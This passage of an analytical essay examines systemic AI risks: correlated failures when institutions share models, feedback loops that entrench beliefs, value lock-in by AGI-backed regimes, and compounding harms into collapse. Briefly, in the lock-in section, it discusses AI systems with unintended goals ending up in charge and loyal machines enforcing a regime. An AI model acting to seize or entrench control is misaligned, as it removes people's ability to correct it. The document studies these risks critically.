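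Competition might also protect people, because companies do better when they give customers what they want. The Pentagon's staff resisted the removal of Claude largely because it was useful to them. Davidson adds that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, so others would copy those who used it well. But people need money to be customers, and culture shapes what they want. If AI produced nearly all culture, people might come to prefer whatever was most profitable to supply.

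Davidson's last objection is that much of the work can wait, because a slow loss of influence would let researchers study it as it happened, with better AI to help them. There might be even more time than gradual scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's imply, because they assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. Waiting is reasonable for steps that people can still reverse, such as a change of software. It is riskier for measures that depend on bargaining power, because a tax on AI or a rule that keeps humans in command of the police would be much easier to win while the state still needs its citizens.

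## Simultaneous failure of systems that share the same models

Institutions that rely on the same AI model are more likely to fail at the same time, even if each one fails no more often than it otherwise would. This matters a great deal if a society can cope with a few failures at once but not with many.

### How sharing changes the odds

Suppose a country has 20 hospitals, and the AI at each one fails on 1 percent of days. Patients can go elsewhere unless the AI fails at ten or more hospitals on the same day.

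| How the hospitals get their AI | Average failures per day | Days with at least one failure | Chance of ten or more on a given day | Average wait for such a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent systems | 0.2 | 18% | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 1.6 trillion years |
| Five independent suppliers, four hospitals each | 0.2 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 280 years |
| Separate systems, but a tenth of failures hit all 20 | 0.2 | 17% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 years |
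| One model for all 20 | 0.2 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 days |

Every row has the same average number of failures, so a regulator who tracked only the average could not tell a safe arrangement from a disastrous one. The single-model arrangement even looks the most reliable, because nothing fails on 99 percent of days.

A small common weakness also removes most of the benefit of using separate systems. Hospitals whose separate systems share a tenth of their failures face a disaster every three years, compared with less than one in the age of the universe if the failures were independent.

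Sharing can still be the right choice if the shared model fails less often. Suppose it fails on only 0.1 percent of days, and each hospital failure costs $1 million. Average losses then fall from $200,000 a day to $20,000. That saving outweighs the risk unless all 20 hospitals failing at once does more than $180 million of extra damage.

Ten failures is a threshold but not a tipping point, because no hospital's failure causes another's. The chance of a disaster rises in proportion to the share of failures that the hospitals have in common.

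### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" shows that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. If both use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With a ranking of its own, it might have found someone the algorithm underrated.

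For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and an algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. But when both use it, their two hires are worth a total of 123.6 on average, compared with 124.2 if both had used human evaluators.

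That loss is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Neither result covers a sudden failure of the shared algorithm, so the main reason to worry about monoculture is the possibility of such a shock.

Systems can also fail together when they share only training data or an underlying model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If three systems each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants, all three would wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000 by chance. Systems trained on the same data reliably exceeded the chance rate. Systems built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, exceeded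 it only sometimes, depending on how the developers had adapted the model.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

An institution that tries to avoid monoculture by buying a model from a different company than its neighbours may still share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

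Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models become more accurate, their failures may therefore become rarer but more alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8 percent of the cases where both were wrong, so a hospital that bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing. Neither company had announced any connection between them.

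*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong, and traced some of their agreement to flaws in the test.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), two of whom had worked on the earlier studies, raise a deeper objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Models can make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two students who fail only the hardest questions will share many mistakes without copying from each other. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the correlations between models shrank, and some became slightly negative.

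But Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from which questions the models got wrong. If all the models are alike, a blind spot they share looks the same as a hard question. They conclude that there is some monoculture in the larger set of models, where the remaining correlations follow companies and model families, but they cannot tell whether there is any in the smaller set.

When every hospital's AI misreads a disease, patients suffer equally whether the models are alike or the disease is hard to recognise. The cause matters for the remedy, because a second supplier can help if the models share a blind spot, but not if every model would misread the disease.

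Tieman and Markou (2026) also found shared errors in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, adjusting for how likely other models were to choose each question's wrong answers. They scored shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs whose writing had the most similar structure scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the shared errors above chance without eliminating them, though nobody has yet tested whether a group of models chosen this way fails less.

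Models' errors are more strongly correlated in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions about events with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, three models are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones, whereas three people, whose errors typically correlate at 0.2, are about as informative as 2.1 independent people.

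The figure overstates the problem, because two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70 percent chance will have identical errors whatever happens. Spiro also found no clear sign that people on a forecasting website had absorbed the models' biases, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

These studies measure wrong answers to the same question, but institutions rarely ask the same question at the same time. A bank assessing a loan and a hospital reading a scan could use the same flawed model for years without failing on the same day. Simultaneous failure needs a common trigger, such as a faulty update, a cyberattack or news that all trading systems process at once.

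Comparing systems in pairs also cannot show how often many of them fail together. In the hospital example, the average correlation between failures at two hospitals is 0.16 with five suppliers and 0.10 when a tenth of failures hit every hospital. Yet disaster is a hundred times less likely with five suppliers, because their failures come in small groups.

### Failures that spread

A failure at one institution can also cause failures at others that do not share its model. More connections between institutions help contain small shocks but spread large ones further. Suppose a bank collapses owing $100 million, split equally among its lenders, and any lender that loses more than $15 million collapses too. If the bank had two lenders, each loses $50 million and both fail. If it had ten, each loses $10 million and they all survive. But if the bank owed $200 million, each of the ten would lose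 $20 million and all ten would fail, whereas with two lenders only those two would fail.

In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts modelled networks in which a node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is a fifth, one failed neighbour is enough to bring down a node with four neighbours but not a node with ten. Large cascades happen only when the number of links is between two limits, as Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* describes. A network with too few links falls into separate pieces, so a failure cannot travel far, while too many links leave most nodes with enough healthy neighbours to keep working.

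Watts found that just below the upper limit, almost every shock dies out, but a rare one spreads through nearly the whole network. A long record of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that such a network is safe. However, *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* points out that a failed node in this model never recovers, so the damage is permanent only by assumption.

Cascades are more abrupt when two networks depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need electricity. When some power stations fail, the computers they supply shut down. This cuts other computers off from the main network, so the power stations that those computers control also fail, and so on.

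The model can be solved exactly for random networks. If each node has four links on average and depends on one node in the other network, the equations give these results:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Nodes still working if the network stands alone | Nodes still working if two networks depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | Almost none |

This is a true tipping point. When about 38.6 percent of nodes have failed, the feedback gain reaches 1 and the working state disappears in a fold, as in the one-variable equation for a tipping system. A single network instead shrinks gradually and falls apart only when 75 percent of its nodes have failed.

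Real hospitals and telephone exchanges have batteries and generators, so they don't stop as soon as the power fails. The same group later found that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Backups can therefore remove the tipping point as well as reduce the damage.

### A market crash, a faulty update and a week of outages

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to US regulators, an investment fund was using a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

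At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 percent. The fall in futures stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return. The crash is evidence that automated systems can form a reinforcing loop, but not that monoculture causes crashes, because the traders did not all use the same software. It also shows that a brief pause can be enough to break such a loop if a safeguard is already in place.

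The outage of 19 July 2024 was a clearer case of many systems failing from a single cause. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed stayed down. Ordinary repair work, usually done by hand on each computer, brought 99 percent of them back in about ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages, so that a fault reaches a few customers before it reaches everyone. An AI company could release a new version of its model in the same way.

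A run of outages in November 2026 may have had separate causes, though it looked like a common failure. Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all had problems within seven days. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the FAA's fault stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The US government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix, JPMorgan a software bug and Apple an internal update.

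Chance can produce such a cluster. If organisations this prominent had two outages a week on average, a week with seven or more would occur about once every four years. Journalists also look harder for outages after a big one, and Marriott's website sign-in problems might otherwise have attracted little notice.

There may still have been an indirect connection. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to the installation of these fixes. When AI finds a flaw in widely used software, many organisations have to change their systems in the same few weeks, and some of those changes go wrong. Their systems can then fail at around the same time even if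 none of the organisations uses AI.

### What financial authorities say

Financial regulators have studied simultaneous failure for longer than most, because banks that rely on similar models tend to sell the same assets at the same time. In a paper he co-wrote in 2020, Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that widespread use of the same data and models could make the financial system more fragile. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers and more closely correlated markets among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability.

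The Bank of England said in April 2025 that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. In its 2024 survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three suppliers of AI models accounted for 44 percent of all the model suppliers that firms named. For cloud computing, the figure was 73 percent, so two banks with different models may still rely on the same data centres.

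These authorities consider this risk plausible, but none has reported a financial crisis caused by a shared AI model. They also have tools suited to the problem, such as tests of how banks would cope if a major supplier failed.

The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold could miss smaller models embedded in critical infrastructure. The hospital example supports their objection, because the chance of a disaster depends on how many hospitals share a model, not on the model's size.

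### What could make an outage permanent

Shared models make rare, very large shocks more likely, but most outages end within days because the people, buildings and records survive. Some of the harm, such as deaths in a hospital, is still permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. A worldwide AI outage could conceivably reach that scale, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if something prevented recovery.

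Recovery could take much longer if nobody could do the work without AI, and it would also be harder if the repair required the failed system. When Facebook's network went down in October 2021, the failure disabled the internal tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, and the outage lasted about six hours. Electricity companies prepare for this problem by keeping some generators that can start without power from the grid. A company whose engineers could no longer repair its AI without the AI's help would need a similar backup, such as an older copy of the model on separate computers.

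Lost data may be impossible to replace. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no outside backup. Officials could restore the hundreds of government services that also went offline, but they couldn't recover the files. A shared AI system with permission to alter records could do similar damage at many institutions at once.

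The most dangerous shared failure might be one that nobody notices. An institution that keeps 90 days of backups can undo data corruption it discovers after 80 days, but after 100 days every backup contains the error. Institutions often discover such errors when their figures differ from everyone else's, but if they all use the same model, their figures will agree.

A second model may not catch the error either. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. Researchers are trying to train models whose errors overlap less, as in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). A cheaper safeguard is to have people check a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. If the model is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance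 of including at least one error, though the checkers must still be able to recognise it.

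## How values and beliefs could become locked in

People who rely on the same AI model may come to share its opinions as well as its mistakes. If almost everyone did, the result could be lock-in, a state in which a set of values, beliefs or arrangements has become dominant and very hard to displace.

AI could lock in values and beliefs in two ways. Millions of people could drift towards the same views by consulting the same models, or a government could use AI to stop anyone from changing the values it had chosen. The first risk grows as people use the models more, but the second depends on who controls the AI, so a government could lock in its values even in a country where hardly anyone talks to a chatbot.

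### Evidence counted twice

Suppose a man suspects that a supplement cures his headaches and mentions this to a chatbot. The company trains its next model on such conversations, and the new chatbot tells him the supplement works. He takes this as independent confirmation, although the answer is partly based on his own earlier opinion. He then talks about the supplement with more confidence, and the company trains the following model on those conversations.

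*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses this loop in equations. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, they all make a new, imperfect observation, the AI updates on the people's beliefs, and the people update on the AI's. The AI gives each person's evidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's evidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0.1 means counting evidence at a tenth of its claimed strength.

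If the AI's confidence rises by one unit, each person's rises by λ₂. The AI then learns from all N − 1 people, so its own confidence rises again by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which is the feedback gain. With one AI and 100 people, the gain reaches 1 when trust is 0.1 in each direction, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

When the gain is below 1, the group eventually finds the right answer, because recycled evidence stays in proportion to real evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the gain is above 1, the group will not converge on the truth. Recycled evidence then grows exponentially, while new observations arrive at a steady rate. At a gain of 1.1, a hundred trips around the loop multiply the recycled evidence almost 14,000 times. New observations then have almost no effect, and the group settles on whatever its early observations suggested.

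However, the false belief may be only slightly wrong. With 100 people, equal trust each way and a gain of 1.1, its typical error calculated from the equations is about 2 percent of the error in a single observation, because independent errors mostly cancel out. A mistake that everyone shared at the start would not cancel. For example, many doctors believed for decades that stress caused stomach ulcers, and a feedback loop that began then could have made them certain of it.

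Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but their equations contain no hysteresis. If trust dropped enough to lower the gain to 0.9, recycled evidence would shrink by 10 percent on each trip, and about 90 trips would undo the growth of the previous hundred. New observations would then lead the group to the truth. The false belief therefore lasts only while people keep trusting the AI too much, which they might do for a long time if nobody around them disagreed.

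### What the threshold depends on

The result relies on users who never discount the loop. They treat the AI as an independent source however often it has learned from them, and its developers treat users' opinions as if the AI had not influenced them. The threshold also depends on how many people share a model:

| Arrangement | Trust each way at which the gain reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| One person with a personal model | 1 |
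| 100 people divided equally among four separate models | 0.2 |
| 100 people with one model | 0.1 |
| A million people with one model | 0.001 |

The table assumes that the AI gives each person the same weight however many there are, which implies that a model with a million users could lock in a false belief even if they barely trusted it. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the AI averaged its users' views instead, each of 100 users would have a weight of 0.01, and the gain would equal λ₂. The gain could then exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves, however many users it had. Nobody appears to have measured these weights for a real model.

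Users can also become more sceptical. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Such distrust weakens the feedback that could lock beliefs in, but here it also made people less likely to give up beliefs that most economists consider false.

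The equations leave out other balancing feedbacks, including fact-checking and whatever an AI learns from experiments or checked proofs instead of from its users.

### Simulated and real users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline will benefit the young. Another copy of the model played an expert, which read all the opinions and sent back a summary. On each topic, the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two opposing camps but converged around 0.9 within 200 rounds.

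All the simulated people were copies of one program, with instructions about how far to trust the expert. They never received new evidence, so the simulation cannot show whether such evidence would have changed their shared opinion.

The researchers looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts that people mentioned, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how widely people's concepts were spread across it. They were most interested in the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

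The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The results around model updates were more consistent. At all three updates with enough data, the trend in diversity bent downwards, although for the last GPT-3.5 update most of the alternative measures showed no clear change. The researchers then followed the heaviest 1 percent of users and adjusted for factors such as language and the passage of time. All six of their measures suggested that updates reduced the diversity of a person's concepts, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

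A feedback loop could explain the drops. But an update also changes what a model does well and what it refuses to do, so people might ask about different things even if the new version had learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. Their measure also records what people discuss, which may differ from what they believe. If half of all users argued for the death penalty and half against it, the two groups' messages would contain nearly the same concepts.

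### Newer evidence on opinions and writing

Experiments provide better evidence that AI can change opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions, some of them with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Afterwards, the attitudes that the tool's users expressed had moved towards its position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the questions included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. The researcher Mor Naaman says few people realise that chatbots are steering them.

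This influence may spread beyond the people who use the AI. In an experiment with 83 participants, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that talking to an opinionated chatbot changed people's stances and how they communicated in a later conversation with another person. But none of these experiments included the second half of the loop, in which a model learns from the opinions it has changed.

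Competing models would help prevent convergence if they pushed people in different directions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. All three shifted the meaning in the same direction, while the students' own revisions had been smaller and more varied. The models altered the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar.

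In the same research, 55 people had access to a model while they wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who let it write much of the text produced nearly 70 percent more neutral essays. The simulated people had instead moved to extremes, so the direction of any convergence may depend on how people use a model. The heavy users had chosen to rely on it and may already have had weaker opinions. About half of the 55 used the model little, and 12 refused to let it write any of the essay.

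Convergence is harder to find outside experiments. An earlier study suggested that conservatives on Reddit began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) traced most of that result to comment length. The earlier study had converted each comment into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, but longer texts score as more alike on this measure regardless of content. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81 percent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. Once they corrected for length, they found no shift in similarity after ChatGPT appeared.

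In a sample of 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, answers on the two largest technical sites seemed more alike after ChatGPT's release only because they had become longer. In a well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser, however, people who received a story idea from AI wrote stories that resembled one another more than those of people who worked alone, and this result held up when checked for the same error.

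AI may affect style more than substance. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that writing had become more uniform while its core content stayed the same.

### Whether falling diversity means lock-in

Even if opinions clearly became less diverse, that would not show that they were locked in, because people also come to agree when they learn something. For example, the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth has almost disappeared, and few people think its disappearance is dangerous.

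Agreement can also be brief or have nothing to do with AI. Liu and Shu found that Reddit comments became more alike in the week of a major political event, but the effect was gone by the sixth week. They also found that comments by left-wing and right-wing users of two political forums grew much more similar between 2019 and 2022, and that this convergence stopped before ChatGPT was released.

Lock-in through mass use requires a loss of diversity, because a belief can become dominant only if the alternatives become rarer. To show lock-in, researchers would also have to find that the shared belief persists after its cause is gone and despite contrary evidence. They could test this by withdrawing the model from a group whose views had converged, presenting good evidence against those views and seeing how many people changed their minds.

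In a small experiment, *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 31 students ChatGPT for five days of creative tasks, while another 30 worked without it. Thirty days after the experiment, both groups listed uses for a sponge without help. The former users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 in the other group, although the two groups had been almost identical at the start. This suggests that an effect of AI can outlast its use, but the experiment measured creative ideas, not moral convictions, and nobody tried to reverse the effect.

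Models could become more varied, which would weaken the pressure towards agreement. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the sameness of AI output is a temporary fault or one that could compound.

### Rulers who need no successors

Values can also become locked in while people still disagree with them, if those people can't change anything. Many rulers have tried to make their values permanent, including Hitler, whose "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. They failed partly because they died, their officials disobeyed or foreign armies invaded.

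Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove these obstacles. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think an institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The argument begins with the claim that copies of an AI could preserve its founders' wishes. Written constitutions leave gaps, but an AI that understood those wishes in detail could apply them to cases the founders never considered. Computers can also store such an AI almost without error. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage to a particular digit, the chance that most copies have that digit wrong is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. Keeping copies on different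 continents would protect against any local disaster.

An AI does not age, so no successor with different views has to take over. Its values might still drift as it learned about a changing world, but the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original and ask it whether later versions had strayed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

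The last step is enforcement by loyal machines, which would not refuse orders as soldiers and police officers sometimes do. MacAskill adds that future rulers might design citizens, most of them AI systems, to approve of the regime, which would make even surveillance unnecessary. Foreign powers would remain a threat to the regime unless one government dominated the world or defence became much easier than attack.

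A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This reinforcing feedback works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. If the regime had a 10 percent chance of falling in every period, its chance of surviving ten periods would be only 35 percent, and it would eventually fall. If the risk halved each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

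### Why values might keep changing

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such institutions are feasible but say much less about how likely they are. They are least sure that AI systems would adopt and keep the intended values, which developers cannot yet guarantee. If developers never solve this problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, so failing at this step would not make the future safe.

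History gives some reason to doubt that lock-in would be permanent, because a regime can eliminate one rival without foreseeing the next or the technology that will help it spread. From 1209 Pope Innocent III waged a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, according to MacAskill, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Yet less than two centuries later the Church could not stop Protestantism, which spread with the help of the printing press.

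MacAskill replies that history could be unpredictable for a long time and still settle into a fixed state, as a roulette ball does. He argues that once a civilisation had invented everything important, no new invention like the printing press could disrupt it. Finnveden and colleagues add that a regime could halt research that threatened its values. These replies work best for a single power that already controls the world, since a country that stopped research while its rivals continued would probably fall behind.

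The deaths of rulers may also matter less than the argument implies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. But they also cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both can be right, since many dictators fall to coups or wars long before old age, while the most secure tend to die in office.

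In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that long life does not keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can last for centuries, but their values often change greatly. Software can last indefinitely, but programmers keep altering it and it decays. Hanson also thinks many long-lived powers could keep competing, so that none could impose its values on the rest. His objection is strong against the idea that immortality alone would lock in values, but weaker when an institution deliberately checks its AI against the original, which no city or firm has been able to do with its founders.

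Others doubt the broader historical picture. MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes this, calling it contentious that history moves from early plasticity to later rigidity. Holden Karnofsky, who also believes AI could make societies stable for billions of years, described lock-in as a weak point of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, though their argument is about machines that do not yet exist.

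Even a regime that lasted for millions of years might not be strictly irreversible, though this would hardly matter to people without power. MacAskill points out that its rulers could still change their minds, but they might never want to. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path dependence", meaning the lasting influence of past events.

### Stability that people might want

Some arrangements are worth preserving. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. The American constitution has preserved some of its founders' liberal values for more than two centuries, but it originally protected slavery, which Americans could abolish because the constitution allowed amendments. An institution could similarly resist all changes except those made through a process people endorsed, such as a democratic vote.

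Protecting that openness might require some lock-in, because society may have to fix some institutions in place to stop anyone from fixing its values more completely. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" in a passage that Hanson quotes. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries and values could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. The danger would be greatest if that power also controlled the AI systems that enforced its rules, because voters who wanted to change course would then depend on those systems to comply with the result.

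## How separate AI harms could combine into a collapse

A society that could survive any one of distrust of evidence, lost skills or a shared outage might not survive all three together. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and a related proposal by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales both depend on this possibility.

### Kasirzadeh's four steps

Kasirzadeh borrows a four-step sequence from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. First, a disturbance occurs, such as a software bug in one AI model. It then spreads through a network, as when one trading error sets off automated responses across a market. Next, its effects compound, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the disturbance feeds back on itself and grows. Finally, the system crosses a critical threshold and changes abruptly. In the accumulative version, many disturbances occur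 over the years, and each leaves society less able to correct the next.

A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates the sequence. By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because governments watch them so closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.

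Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario describes how each harm could make the others worse, but Kasirzadeh does not estimate how strong any of these links are or where the critical threshold lies. Almost all the feedback in the story is reinforcing. Under the hypothesis, a modest shock is enough to bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in the scenario is a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

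### Bales's three claims

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact and together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has unlimited ambitions.

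Most of the argument for the second claim concerns society's general capacity to respond to problems, which AI harms could weaken in four ways. Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract, because people shut out of the elite may try to overthrow those in power, and the conflict weakens the state. Frequent harms could leave institutions with little spare capacity, as Covid did to British hospitals. Rich people might fail to act because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from the damage. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are.

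Interactions can also reduce harm. For example, Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident could lead to careful regulation, which then prevents other harms. Bales sets such cases aside because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong, and compares this to NASA studying how a space mission might fail without arguing that it will.

Bales therefore argues only that a catastrophe is plausible, not that it is probable. A conclusion that depends on three plausible claims can still be improbable. If each claim had a 30 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be under 3 percent. With humanity's future at stake, even that chance would justify a good deal of research.

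### How one harm can double another

An example with invented numbers shows how two harms that are manageable separately could become unmanageable together. Suppose a country has 100 repair crews, each of which can restore one electrical substation a day. If half of them strike over jobs lost to AI when few repairs are needed, hardly anyone notices. If a cyberattack disables 1,000 substations while all the crews are working, repairs take ten days. But if the attack comes during the strike, repairs take 20 days. A hospital with enough generator fuel for 14 days could get through either event alone, but perhaps not both at once.

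The extra damage occurs because the strike changes what the attack does. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if no harm changes the size of another, expected losses add up, even if the harms tend to happen together.

The power still comes back after 20 days. For the damage to sustain itself, it would also have to reduce the country's capacity for repair. Suppose the attackers disable 60 substations every day, and every ten substations out of service stop one more crew from working, because crews need telephones and fuel pumps. Normally the crews can keep up. During a strike they fall behind, and what happens afterwards depends on how long the strike lasted:

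| Length of strike | Substations out of service at its end | After the strikers return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 61 | Crews clear the backlog in 2 days |
| 10 days | 159 | Crews clear the backlog in 6 days |
| 16 days | 359 | Crews clear the backlog in 25 days |
| 17 days | 405 | The backlog grows until no crew can work, about 50 days later |

The tipping point is at 400 substations, where 40 crews cannot work and the other 60 can only just keep up with the new damage. Past that point, ending the strike is not enough to shrink the backlog, but it would start to shrink if a neighbouring country sent 20 crews on day 17. Outside help could therefore reverse the collapse unless every country needed its own crews at the same time, which is a good reason to fear a global crisis more than a series of national ones.

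West Africa's Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015 shows that separate harms can interact. Clinics closed, and many patients stayed away for fear of infection. In one study covered by the review *Effects of the West Africa Ebola Virus Disease on Health-Care Utilization*, HIV testing in Guinea fell by 46 percent.

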